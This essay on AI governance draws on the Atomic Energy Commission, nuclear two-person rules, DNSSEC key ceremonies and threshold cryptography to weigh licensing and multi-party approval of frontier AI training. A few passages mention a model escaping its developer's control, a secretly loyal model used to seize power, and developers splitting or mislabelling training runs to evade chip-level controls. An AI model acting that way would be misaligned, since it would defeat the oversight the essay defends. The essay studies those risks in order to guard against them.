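During the Second World War, the US Army ran the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, Congress transferred the project's laboratories, factories and weapons to the new Atomic Energy Commission. The commission also owned all the country's fissionable material, such as plutonium and enriched uranium, which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Only the commission could own plants that made this material, except for research facilities too small to produce enough for a bomb in a reasonable time.

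Scientists did not need a licence for nuclear research. But many experiments needed fissionable material, and the commission could refuse to supply it or take it back from someone who used it unsafely. The commission could therefore stop a dangerous project by controlling one scarce input, without approving every researcher's plans.

Congress also controlled information. The Act classed all information about making atomic weapons, producing fissionable material or using it to generate power as "restricted data", unless the commission decided that publication would do no harm. A physicist who designed a reactor without seeing any government documents could therefore have created a secret. People later called such information "born secret". Anyone who passed on restricted data in order to injure the United States could face the death penalty. Before a contractor or licence holder let someone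 see restricted data, the FBI had to investigate that person's "character, associations, and loyalty", and the commission had to clear them.

The Act also revoked patents on inventions useful only for making fissionable material or nuclear weapons, and compensated the owners. For other nuclear inventions, the commission could let its licence holders use a patent for a reasonable fee, even without the owner's consent. Current American proposals for regulating private AI developers are much milder. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, as its sponsors describe it, a secretary could stop a company from training a model, but the company would still own its chips and patents.

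### Who was supposed to restrain it

The president appointed the five commissioners with the Senate's consent and could dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Congress probably could not give an AI commission the same protection today, because the Supreme Court struck down the same wording for the Federal Trade Commission in *Slaughter*.

Congress wanted civilians in charge. The armed forces had a liaison committee that could object to the commission's decisions on military matters, but the president settled any dispute. Civilian custody of the bombs did not last. According to *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, from The President and the Bomb, the military had custody of nearly every weapon from Eisenhower's presidency onward, though it still needed presidential authority to use one.

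Two other provisions of the Act would suit an AI licensing law. One let courts review the commission's decisions under the Administrative Procedure Act. Congress later exempted most export-control decisions from that kind of review. The other required the commission to refuse a licence, or attach conditions to it, if the licensed activity might foster a monopoly. An AI agency with that duty would have to consider how each approval affected competition as well as whether the training run was safe.

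Congress oversaw the commission through a Joint Committee on Atomic Energy of nine senators and nine representatives, with no more than five of each from one party. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed", and every nuclear bill in either chamber went to it. This gave a small group of legislators time to learn a difficult subject. It also meant that a member of Congress who doubted nuclear power had no other committee to turn to.

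The committee became the commission's partner as much as its overseer, and often wanted to move faster than the commission did. In 1956 two of its Democratic members introduced a bill that would have ordered the commission to build six experimental power plants as fast as possible, but Congress narrowly rejected it. According to Power Magazine, the arrangement blurred executive and legislative authority. When legislators push an agency to move faster, they share responsibility for what it approves and have less reason to expose its mistakes. Congress abolished the committee in 1977.

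### How private companies came in

By 1954, Congress wanted private companies to build nuclear power plants. According to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), the United States did not urgently need the electricity. Officials mainly feared that Britain and the Soviet Union would get ahead. Commissioner Thomas Murray warned of a "nuclear power race" that the Soviets might use to win allies.

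The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 ended the government's monopoly on technical data and let companies build and run reactors under licence. It gave the AEC three jobs: continue making weapons, encourage commercial nuclear power, and protect the public from its dangers. Walker and Wellock, who wrote as historians at the agency that later took over the AEC's regulatory work, conclude that one body could not do all three well.

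At first, the government continued to own the fuel and lent it to reactor operators. In 1964 Congress allowed companies to own it, though they still needed a licence. But the government kept the plants that enriched uranium, so it still controlled the supply. An AI law could likewise let companies own their models while keeping an input they all need under public control.

### The Fermi reactor, 1956–1966

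In January 1956, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build the Enrico Fermi reactor on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit and 30 miles from Toledo. It was to be a fast breeder, which makes more fissionable material than it consumes. Engineers had much less experience with breeders than with the water-cooled reactors in earlier applications.

The commission's outside safety advisers reported privately that there was too little information to show that the reactor could run at that site without endangering the public. They also doubted that the company could answer their questions before the planned start.

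The public learned of this largely by accident. At a budget hearing in June, a congressman suggested that the utilities never meant to build the reactor. Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman, replied that they would break ground on 8 August and that he planned to attend, although the commission had not yet decided whether to grant the permit. The next day Murray, while arguing for more research money, revealed the advisers' doubts. When the Joint Committee asked for the report, the commission offered it only if the committee kept it confidential. The commission also refused to give Michigan's governor a copy.

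The commission's staff were more optimistic because the company had promised to run tests. On 2 August the commissioners approved construction by three votes to one, with Murray dissenting. They added the word "conditional" to the permit, since the company would need a separate licence to operate. Harold Vance, who voted in favour, admitted that they would not ordinarily issue a permit before they were satisfied about safety. But he said that waiting "might delay a very important program".

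This resembles capture but doesn't fit the strict definition well, because that definition requires the industry to have caused the departure from the public interest. The utilities wanted the permit, but most power companies were wary of nuclear energy, and the commission was trying to persuade them to invest. It also feared that Congress would order it to build the plants itself if private companies did not. Walker and Wellock observe that officials found it easier to assume that someone would solve the safety problems than that someone would build the reactors. An AI agency told to keep the United States ahead of China could make the same mistake without any company lobbying it.

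The Joint Committee was furious, partly because the commission had withheld information from it. Its chairman, Senator Clinton Anderson, wrote three reforms: the safety advisers would have a permanent place in law, the commission would have to publish their reports on licence applications, and every reactor application would get a public hearing. The commission opposed all three. Anderson attached them to a bill the commission badly wanted, which would provide $500 million of government accident insurance for each reactor on top of the $60 million available from private insurers. The bill became law in 1957. Commissioners could still overrule their advisers, but the public would be able to see that they had done so.

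Several labour unions challenged the permit through the hearing procedure in the 1954 Act. *Atomic Energy Law*, a contemporary case note in the Michigan Law Review, records that the commission upheld its own decision in 1959 and that an appeals court then set the permit aside. The U.S. Supreme Court restored the permit by seven votes to two in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961). Justice Brennan, writing for the majority, reasoned that the commission could wait to make its definitive safety finding until the company asked to operate the reactor. He also treated the Joint Committee's failure to change the licensing procedure as a sign that Congress accepted it. So the committee's closeness to the commission made the commission harder to challenge in court, even though the committee's members had protested about this permit.

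Justice Douglas argued in dissent that the second decision would not be made freely, because once a company has spent millions on a reactor, the pressure to let it run is much greater than before construction. An AI developer that had paid for a large training run would put an approving body under the same pressure, which is a reason to examine the run before it begins.

The Fermi reactor started up in 1963. In October 1966, a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the fuel melted. No dangerous amount of radiation reached the public, but the reactor did not run again until 1970, and it closed permanently in 1972. The accident doesn't settle whether the permit was a mistake. The advisers had been right that nobody understood the reactor well enough, but the commission could point out that the safety systems had protected Detroit.

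### Oppenheimer's clearance, 1954

A fixed term protected Murray when he embarrassed his colleagues over the Fermi reactor. He stayed until his term ended in 1957, though Eisenhower did not reappoint him. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, had no such protection. He chaired the commission's main scientific advisory committee from 1947 to 1952. In 1949 that committee advised against a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, but President Truman went ahead with the bomb.

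In November 1953, William Borden, who had recently been the Joint Committee's staff director, wrote to the FBI that Oppenheimer was probably a Soviet agent. The commission suspended Oppenheimer's security clearance the next month. Its charges covered his communist friends and relatives in the 1930s and 1940s, false statements he had made to wartime security officers, and his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. A three-member panel heard the case in the spring of 1954. It found him loyal but voted two to one against restoring his clearance. On 29 June, the day before his consulting contract was due to expire, the commissioners agreed, four to one. Strauss and Murray both voted with the majority, and Murray, alone among the commissioners, called Oppenheimer disloyal.

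The hearing was unfair in ways that became clearer later. Oppenheimer's lawyers could not see some of the evidence against him, while the FBI listened in on his conversations with them and sent reports to Strauss. In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm cancelled the decision. The Department of Energy's *Secretary Granholm Statement on DOE Order Vacating 1954 Atomic Energy Commission Decision* (2022) says that the commission had broken its own regulations.

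The commissioners said they had relied on Oppenheimer's character and associations, not on his opinions about the bomb. He had admitted lying to security officers, so they had a non-political ground for their decision. But officials already knew most of the facts when the commission cleared him in 1947. The broad test of "character, associations, and loyalty" let the commissioners use old facts against a man whose advice had since made him powerful enemies.

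Losing the clearance ended his work for the government, because he could no longer see the secrets he was meant to advise on. No other American organisation could offer him an equivalent role. An AI researcher who falls out with OpenAI can go to Anthropic or Google DeepMind, or speak publicly. If the government classified frontier research and put it in one project, the project's leaders could silence a critic by withdrawing access. That would weaken the approval process, because safety cases provide little assurance if the people best able to find their flaws are afraid to point them out.

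### Larger reactors and an unwelcome test

In the mid-1960s, utilities suddenly began ordering many nuclear plants, and the commission struggled to keep up. Walker and Wellock report that between 1965 and 1970 its regulatory staff grew by about 50%, while its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600%. So each employee had nearly five times as much work. The average time for a construction permit review, a process one utility executive compared to the Spanish Inquisition, rose from about a year to more than 18 months.

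Reactors also grew in size faster than anyone gained experience running them. The 515-megawatt Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey took six years to go from order to operation, and in that time the commission approved construction of 38 larger units. Frontier AI developers also build systems much larger than any they have used for long, and an approving body would face the same pressure to assume that a larger system will behave like the previous one.

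In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho tested the emergency system that was supposed to flood an overheating reactor with water. They used an electrically heated model core nine inches long; a real core is 144 inches long. About 90% of the emergency water escaped through the broken pipe without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in many ways, so the result did not show that the real systems would fail. But it was unexpected and cast doubt on the calculations behind plants already in operation.

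The commission tried to settle the matter quietly, withholding the test results even from the Joint Committee and hurrying out temporary safety rules. For years it had also moved money from safety research on existing reactors to the fast breeder, which both it and the committee considered urgent. When the results came out, critics could plausibly say that the commission cared more about building reactors than about their safety. A body that promotes a technology has reason to avoid paying for tests that might stop it, and to keep bad results secret.

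### The Calvert Cliffs judgment, 1971

The AEC's first serious defeat from outside concerned fish and rivers rather than radiation. The National Environmental Policy Act, which took effect on 1 January 1970, required federal agencies to consider how their decisions would affect the environment. The AEC worried that this would delay licences. In December 1970 it issued rules under which it would rely on other agencies' environmental assessments, and its licensing boards would consider environmental questions only if someone raised them. The rules would not apply until March 1971.

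Environmental groups sued over how the rules applied to Calvert Cliffs, a nuclear plant under construction on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland. On 23 July 1971 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against the commission. The judges wrote in *Calvert Cliffs' Coord. Com. v. United States A. E. Com'n* (1971) that the commission had to take the initiative rather than sit back "like an umpire" while others argued. It had to examine environmental effects at every important stage and weigh each plant's benefits against its environmental costs. Environmental Law Reporter's *Landmark decision on the National Environmental Policy Act* (1971) pointed out that the ruling was implicitly a warning to every other federal agency too.

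The court enforced the commission's duty to examine Calvert Cliffs' environmental effects, without deciding that the plant was harmful or ordering anyone to abandon it. Enforcing that duty is easier for judges than deciding whether a reactor is safe. In the Fermi case, where safety was the issue, the Supreme Court had left the judgement to the commission. An AI law that only required an agency to approve "safe" training runs would give a court little to enforce. If the law also required the agency to consider specific evidence, publish its reasons and respond to its advisers, people affected by the decision could sue when the agency failed to do so.

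The judgment changed the commission's behaviour partly because its leadership changed in the same summer. James Schlesinger, the new chairman, chose not to appeal, despite protests from utilities with plants almost ready to run. In October he told an industry audience that the commission would act as a referee and no longer fight the industry's political battles.

### Separating promotion from regulation

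After the Fermi permit, staff of the Joint Committee considered splitting the commission but advised against it, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would have trouble recruiting experts. A proposal for an AI regulator will probably meet the same objection, with some justification. Congress split the commission 18 years later, in the Energy Reorganization Act of October 1974. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing and safety, and the Energy Research and Development Administration took over the weapons and development work, which eventually went to the Department of Energy.

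Separation gave the safety regulator one main job, but it did not stop a president who wanted more reactors from intervening. The American Nuclear Society's *The transformation of the NRC* recounts that President Trump ordered the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale in May 2025, a month before he dismissed Christopher Hanson. The order required proposed rules within nine months and final rules within 18.

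### How much of this applies to AI?

People who write about AI have drawn on different parts of nuclear history. Leopold Aschenbrenner and the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission looked to the Manhattan Project, which suggests what a government can build quickly in an emergency. The AEC is a better guide to what happens to the monopoly afterward. Hastings-Woodhouse drew on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, but that board can only make recommendations, while the body she proposes could refuse approval. Waqar Zaidi and Allan Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021) studies the failed attempts between 1944 and 1951 to put nuclear energy under international control. It concludes that secrecy is likely to play an important and perhaps harmful role in governing other powerful technologies.

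The biggest difference is that a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the original where it was, while a kilogram of plutonium can be in only one place and takes a large plant to make. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent to fissionable material, because only a few companies can make them and frontier training needs huge numbers of them. The proposal for a joint project of the United States and its allies with preferential access to chips therefore comes closest to the 1946 approach. But chips have many harmless uses, and private companies already own millions of them.

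A limit on chips or computing power would also become less effective over time, because a computing cluster that was safely below the limit would become more capable as algorithms improved. By contrast, the minimum amount of plutonium in a bomb depends mostly on physics, so the 1946 Act could exempt small research facilities without much fear that they would soon be able to make a bomb.

The government also started from a much stronger position in 1946. It had paid for the technology and already owned the important plants, and there was no nuclear power industry to object. Frontier AI came from private companies that now have tens of billions of dollars in revenue and customers worldwide. A government that wanted the AEC's powers would have to take them from those companies, probably at enormous cost, and would depend on them for expertise from the start. Ordinary regulatory capture would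 therefore be a greater danger than it was for the AEC, which in its early years had more nuclear experts than the companies it regulated.

Even the Commission's original monopoly did not extend beyond American borders. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and Britain followed in 1952, despite the secrecy rules and the death penalty. Software would be even harder to keep in one country.

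The timing of approval may matter most. The AEC could approve a reactor's construction and decide later whether to let it run, because a reactor without fuel poses no nuclear danger. Splitting approval the same way between pretraining and internal deployment would be much less safe, because an AI model can act while it is still in training, as one did at OpenAI in September 2026.

The unions waited 58 months for the Supreme Court to rule on the Fermi permit, and the reactor had still not started when the Court ruled. The Calvert Cliffs ruling came less than eight months after the rules it overturned, but even that would have been too late to stop a three-month training run.

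## Do two-person rules and multi-party authorisation work?

Courts would rarely be quick enough to stop a dangerous training run, so another safeguard is to require multi-party authorisation before it starts. This means that several separate people or institutions must consent. The two-person rule is the simplest form, and under a k-of-n rule any k of n designated approvers are enough. The US armed forces use such rules for nuclear weapons, and internet engineers use one for a key that protects the internet's address system from forgery. The rules seem to work well in both cases, but these tasks are narrower than deciding whether to train a more powerful AI.

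### What the nuclear rules prevent

The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) requires at least two authorised people to be present during almost any operation with a nuclear weapon. Each must know the task well enough to notice an incorrect or unauthorised step. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013) describes the aim as preventing "a lone individual" from doing something wrong to a weapon. The instruction allows exceptions in an emergency that immediately threatens people's safety or the weapon's security.

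Many weapons also have a coded lock, called a permissive action link, that keeps the warhead's arming circuit switched off until someone enters the right code. Two conspiring technicians could get around the two-person rule, but they would still lack the code, which would at least delay them.

These measures guard against unauthorised use. The department's standard is to prevent anyone from deliberately launching a weapon "except upon execution of emergency war orders or when directed by competent authority".

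Only the US president can order the use of a nuclear weapon. This "sole authority" has been official policy since 1948 (Knight-Boyle, *All the King's Weapons*, 2025). The president doesn't have to consult anyone and can order a strike even if every adviser objects. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), military advisers must then transmit and implement the order.

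The president reads out a code from a card to prove his identity. Officers at a command centre turn his order into a short encrypted message, and launch crews compare its codes with ones in their safes. For land-based missiles, five crews of two officers each control a squadron of 50. A crew votes to launch by turning its keys, and two votes are enough, so the missiles would launch even if three crews refused. This 2-of-5 rule makes an authorised launch hard to prevent, presumably so that it can go ahead even if an attack has destroyed some of the launch centres.

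The crews also have almost no way to judge the order. From their underground bunkers, they can check that the message is genuine, but they don't know why the president sent it. Military law requires them to disobey an illegal order, but Knight-Boyle points out that only the senior officers who receive the order from the president would know enough to recognise that it was illegal. General C. Robert Kehler, who once commanded the US nuclear forces, told her that if an order had come outside a crisis, he would have asked the president for more information. He thought it implausible that officers would simply carry out an illegal order, though he couldn't rule it out.

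Officials have twice tried to add an informal check on the US president's power to launch nuclear weapons. In 1974 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger, worried by President Nixon's behaviour, told officers to get approval from him or Secretary of State Henry Kissinger if Nixon ordered a launch. After the attack on the Capitol in January 2021, General Mark Milley, the country's most senior officer, told those involved in nuclear command to call him if a launch order came. Neither Schlesinger nor Milley had the legal power to block a launch, and their subordinates would not have had to obey them.

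The two-person rules for nuclear weapons require several people to carry out an order, but they still let one person decide to give it. An AI company could copy them by requiring two engineers to enter codes before its largest cluster starts a job. That would stop a rogue engineer from secretly training a model. It would do little to stop a chief executive who ordered a run against the safety team's advice, because the engineers would only be confirming that the order was real.

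### Dividing the decision itself

Several proposals would give someone other than the president a formal say in a nuclear launch. A bill from Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would require Congress to approve any first use of nuclear weapons. Representative Scott Peters would have the defense secretary certify to Congress that a first-strike order is valid and legal. The national security experts Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman suggest having the defense secretary certify that the order is valid and the attorney general certify that it is legal, except when the country is under attack.

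Knight-Boyle doubts that these proposals would solve the problem. Officials might argue over whether an attack had begun, and the delay could confuse the chain of command or weaken deterrence. She also objects to giving unelected officials what amounts to a veto over an elected president.

The objection that a second signature takes too long is strong for nuclear weapons, since a president facing incoming missiles might have less than ten minutes to decide. It is much weaker for AI training, which takes months. In the illustrative model of delay, a developer that waited a week for a second signature would fall about 4% behind if capability doubled every four months, and about 17% behind if it doubled every month. Either setback would matter, but a company could bear it.

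The two-certificate proposal has another weakness that does carry over to AI. The president chooses both certifying officials and can dismiss them, and a rule that requires several signatures offers limited protection if one person can replace all the signers. In October 1973 Nixon's attorney general and deputy attorney general both left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Their refusals badly damaged Nixon politically, but the next official in line carried out the dismissal.

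A multi-party rule must also specify what happens when an approver can't be reached. During the Cold War, presidents authorised some commanders in advance to use nuclear weapons if they couldn't reach the White House. Until 1968, standing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack. President Johnson's advisers thought this far too dangerous, and he changed the orders. Later administrations gradually ended advance authorisation. An AI law would face a milder version of the problem if approvers were ill, travelling or out of office. An emergency exception for those cases could become the easiest way around the rule.

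### The internet's root key

The Domain Name System translates names, such as those of websites, into the numerical addresses that computers use. DNSSEC, a set of security extensions, adds digital signatures that let a computer check whether someone has tampered with an answer in transit. The signatures form a chain that begins at the top of the system, the root zone. Whoever controlled the private key at the start of that chain could help pass off forged addresses as genuine.

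Public Technical Identifiers (PTI), an affiliate of the nonprofit that coordinates internet names (ICANN), keeps this key inside tamper-resistant devices at secure sites. Staff and outside volunteers meet for a "key ceremony" to use it. According to PTI's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025), activating a device takes at least seven people in four roles. An administrator and a witness open the secure room together. Two safe controllers, one from each of two pairs, give access to the equipment and the deposit boxes. Three of seven "crypto officers" then use their own physical keys to take out the cards that activate the device.

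PTI's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires the seven crypto officers to come from separate organisations with no ties to PTI, ICANN or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* says ICANN and its partners invite respected outsiders to take part so that the wider internet community will trust the result. Every card has the same PIN, 11223344, which the policy publishes, so the protection comes from keeping the cards in locked boxes that no one person can reach.

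PTI assumes that 5% of its trusted people are dishonest and aims for a less than one-in-a-million chance that a group of them could misuse the key. The 3-of-7 rule alone would not meet that target, because the chance that at least three of seven officers are dishonest is about 0.38%. But a conspiracy also needs the administrator (a 5% chance of being dishonest), the witness (5%) and at least one person from each pair of safe controllers (9.75% for each pair). If each person's honesty is independent of the others', the combined chance is about one in 11 million.

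The arrangement also has to keep working when people lose things. Seven outsiders hold shares of a secret that protects the backup copies of the key, and any five shares can restore it, so two can be lost without harm. PTI makes each holder prove once a year that they still have their share. American presidents' nuclear codes have been less well protected against loss. Knight-Boyle recounts that Bill Clinton reportedly lost his for months, and that the FBI had to recover Ronald Reagan's from a hospital bin after the 1981 attempt to kill him.

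In April 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic was stopping travel, PTI changed its policy to let a ceremony produce signatures further ahead than usual if later ceremonies might not be possible. The exception requires PTI and Verisign to agree and the senior managers of both to approve. An AI law could likewise name in advance the people who can invoke an emergency exception and limit what it allows.

PTI and Verisign have been replacing the root key, a delicate job due to finish in October 2026. CircleID's *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover*, an account by people involved in the work, describes it as smooth and predictable. This is good evidence that a k-of-n rule can protect something valuable for years without paralysing the organisation.

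However, the crypto officers watch a device carry out a planned procedure and can check that it has signed the right thing. They do not decide which websites exist or where their names lead, and they have little to gain from approving or refusing. People who approve AI training would have to judge disputed evidence about a model that doesn't exist yet, while companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars waited for the answer.

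### How cryptography enforces the rule

A k-of-n rule written in a company handbook depends on staff following it. Threshold cryptography can make an action mathematically impossible without enough approvers. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published the classic method, which divides a secret number into shares.

Suppose the secret is 7 and any three of five people should be able to recover it. Someone picks a curve that starts at 7, such as f(x) = 7 + 2x + 3x², and gives each person one point on it:

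| Person | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 12 | 23 | 40 | 63 | 92 |

Three points determine a curve of this kind, so any three people can work out where it starts. The first three, for example, can compute 3 × 12 − 3 × 23 + 40 = 7. Two people learn nothing useful, because for every possible secret there is a curve of this kind that passes through both their points. A 5-of-7 rule uses a curve that takes five points to determine. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic in which numbers wrap around, so that a set with too few shares reveals nothing about the secret.

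In simple secret sharing, the whole secret exists on one computer when the approvers combine their shares. Anyone who controls that computer could copy the secret and never need the approvers again. Threshold signatures avoid this by having each approver use a share to produce part of a signature. Any k parts combine into a valid signature without anyone reassembling the key.

For AI training, the approvers could sign a digital fingerprint of a file describing the run, including its code, its data, the most computing power it could use and the date the permission expired. If an engineer later changed the file, the fingerprint would no longer match and the approval would be invalid. But the signatures would prove only that enough people had agreed to the description, not that it was honest, that the approvers had understood it, or that nobody had threatened them.

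### How many approvers should there be?

Suppose a dangerous run comes before n approvers, k of whom must agree. Each approver is independently corrupt with probability p, and the honest ones always refuse. The chance of wrongful approval is the chance that at least k approvers are corrupt:

P(wrongful approval) = Σ C(n,i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to n.

Here C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i people from n. Under a 3-of-5 rule with p = 5%, the probability of exactly three corrupt approvers is 10 × 0.05³ × 0.95². Adding the much smaller probabilities for four and five gives a total of about 0.12%.

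Approvers can also block a safe run out of spite, excessive caution or loyalty to a rival. Under a k-of-n rule, blocking a run takes n − k + 1 refusals. The table assumes each approver refuses a safe run 5% of the time.

| Rule | Wrongful approval | Wrongful refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.00003% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.003% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.12% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 2.3% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 23% |

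Requiring unanimity almost eliminates wrongful approval, but it lets any one person stop a run. A safe model is more likely to be stopped if it needs several approvals. If Hastings-Woodhouse's board had five members and required unanimity at each of its four checkpoints, it would stop about 64% of safe models. If it instead required four votes out of five, as her supermajority rule implies, it would stop about 9%.

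The best number of required approvals, k, depends on whether a bad approval or a bad refusal is worse. If a bad approval could cause a catastrophe and a bad refusal causes a delay of a few months, requiring 4 of 5 people to approve looks better than requiring 3. A 2-of-5 rule would make sense only if failing to act were the greater danger, as the designers of the missile crews' rule evidently believed it was.

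These calculations all assume that the approvers go wrong independently. If there is also a 2% chance that one patron, such as a president or a wealthy investor, secretly controls all five, the chance of wrongful approval under a 3-of-5 rule rises to 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0012, or about 2.1%, roughly 18 times as high as before.

Stricter voting hardly helps, because the patron controls everyone. Requiring all five approvers to agree reduces the risk only from 2.1% to 2.0%, and even an honest board would then wrongly refuse 23% of safe runs. Adding approvers doesn't help much either. A 6-of-11 rule would have a risk of only 0.0006% if the approvers were independent, but the patron raises it to 2.0%.

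Limiting how many approvers one patron can reach works much better. If the patron could control only two of the five, a corrupt majority would also need at least one of the other three to be corrupt, which has a 14% chance. The overall risk under a 3-of-5 rule would then be about 0.4%, less than a fifth of what it was. So having approvers with different employers, funders and political sponsors matters more than having many approvers.

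PTI's risk estimate of one in 11 million is probably too low, because some of the seven people at a ceremony work for PTI or ICANN, and a manager could put pressure on several of them at once. The outside crypto officers offset much of this added risk, because a conspiracy still needs three of them.

Honest approvers can also fail together if they all rely on the same evidence. If there were a 2% chance that someone had falsified the safety case convincingly, five honest approvers would be about as likely to fail as five who shared a patron. They could also all miss a flaw if they used the same AI model to help them read the safety case and it missed that flaw every time. One approver who ran separate tests and caught half of the false safety cases could halve this risk, but only by convincing enough of the others, because under a 3-of-5 rule the other four could outvote that approver.

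### Shared control of computing

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues, suggested applying such rules to large computing clusters. Several parties would have to consent before anyone could use a cluster for an especially risky training run, much as nuclear weapons cannot be armed without codes from elsewhere. The proposal was a direction for research, and AI companies had nothing like it in place in 2024.

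Later work looked at building the rule into the chips. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, the 2025 proposal for chips that need a licence to join a very large run, several bodies could issue the licences jointly. For a 3-of-5 rule, each chip could store the public keys of five approvers and join the run only with valid signatures from three. A chief executive could order a run, but the hardware would not perform it until enough outsiders had agreed. This would divide the decision itself, as long as the approvers were free to refuse.

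The company or agency that updates the chips' internal software might still be able to change the rule, for example by lowering k to 1 or replacing the approvers' keys with its own. Changing the rule should therefore require at least as many signatures as approving a run. A developer could also split successor training into pieces small enough to need no permission, or describe it as something harmless, since a chip can count its calculations more easily than it can identify their purpose.

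Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* suggests multi-party authorisation for autonomous weapons, to make it harder for a government to use them against domestic opponents. It notes that South Korean commanders refused orders during the country's 2024 constitutional crisis, whereas an army of machines might obey. Requiring several people to authorise an order before machines carry it out would be valuable because some of those people could refuse. The paper also calls for a plan to spread power among several parties in any future government AI project and to require outside audits, but it leaves the details to others.

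### What AI companies require today

Some developers already use multi-party authorisation to protect model weights from theft. OpenAI wrote in 2024 that access to sensitive resources, including weights, required approval from several people and expired after a set time. When Anthropic tightened security for Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said that access to the weights needed authorisation from two parties.

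These rules make theft by one employee harder, but they have the same limits as the two-person rule for nuclear weapons. The approvers all work for the company, so they depend on the same chief executive. Anthropic's 2025 security standard also excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats it claimed to stop. And a rule about who can access the weights does not control what an approved system does with them. Once a company has connected model A to its research cluster, A can keep working on its successor without further approval.

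No frontier developer appears to require consent from anyone outside the company before it starts training a successor model. METR's evaluators at Anthropic could not veto such training, and the White House Accord doesn't give outside auditors a veto either. A board committee may include non-employees, but it is still part of the company. The companies' published policies don't describe any outsider who holds a key to the computers.

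A developer could start with a smaller step than giving outsiders control of every run. OpenAI, for example, could keep the power to halt its research models but require two of three outside organisations to agree before it restarted them after a serious incident. If this rule had existed in October 2026, OpenAI would have had to persuade those organisations that its research environments were safe, and they could have insisted on checking the repairs themselves. OpenAI would need to give up control over which organisations served and for how long, because otherwise it could replace any that refused.

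## How can the approval power be made answerable and open to challenge?

Several independent keyholders can stop one corrupt official from approving a dangerous run, but they don't help a developer they have all wrongly refused or a citizen who suspects them of approving something reckless. Both need contestability, which is the ability to learn the reasons for a decision, challenge it and have it changed. Anthropic had very little contestability in June 2026. The letter that shut down two of its models gave no specific reasons, and export law left the company few ways to fight the order in court.

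Congress could write better rules into a licensing law, and other institutions have already tried most of them. Each rule makes a particular abuse harder, but also takes time or reduces secrecy or flexibility.

### A narrow standard, applied equally

An official who can refuse a run for any reason could abuse that power. A law could limit the approving body to judging technical safety, such as whether the developer can contain the model, monitor it and protect its weights from theft. The body could not then refuse a run because the developer's chief executive had criticised the president. Any condition it set would have to reduce a technical danger, so it also could not demand a model that favours the governing party.

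Anthropic has drafted a federal bill with a standard of this kind. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable danger of soon causing over $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could seek a block, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington. Under this law, the department would have had to convince a judge in June that the Amazon researchers' jailbreak threatened damage on that scale. It would probably have failed if Anthropic's own tests were right.

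A narrow standard can leave out real dangers. A model secretly loyal to its developer's chief executive might not meet any of these conditions until someone used it to seize power. Near-term harm is also very hard to show for a model that nobody has trained yet, so Anthropic's test works much better for decisions about releasing a model than for decisions about training its successor. A law on training could instead require the developer to show that it can contain and monitor the model throughout the run. Officials could judge that before any harm was imminent.

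Even a narrow standard allows favouritism if officials apply it more strictly to one company than to another. The law could require the same tests and questions for similar runs, and a written explanation for any exception. The agency could also publish how long each developer waited and how many extra requests each received, without revealing the evidence. If one developer waited 90 days and its rival 20, that wouldn't prove bias, but legislators could ask the agency to explain the difference. These rules would make reviews somewhat rigid. A company that has hidden incidents before deserves closer questioning, but officials worried about complaints might go too easy on it.

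### Who appoints the approvers, and for how long?

If one politician chooses every approver, friendly appointees can interpret the standard however that politician likes. Splitting the choice among institutions makes this harder, although the US Constitution limits Congress's role in appointments. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot appoint officials who enforce federal law, so its leaders could at most recommend names to the president.

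Staggered terms slow a takeover. Suppose a board has five members who serve ten years each, with one seat opening every two years. A president would fill two seats in a four-year term, too few for a majority. But since *Slaughter*, a president could probably dismiss the other three members. The schedule would then protect the board only if the Senate refused to confirm compliant replacements. Split appointments also tend to produce deadlock and empty seats.

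Federal judges are much harder to remove. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves secret surveillance, has 11 judges, whom the Chief Justice picks from the federal bench for seven-year terms, according to PolicyRisk. They can't serve a second term, so they have no reason to rule with reappointment in mind. But the Chief Justice chooses alone, so this protects better against presidents than against a partisan Chief Justice.

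### What the surveillance court shows about secret review

When the US government wants to monitor a suspected spy or terrorist inside the country, it usually needs approval from the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court. The judges normally hear only from the government, because telling the suspect would defeat the purpose.

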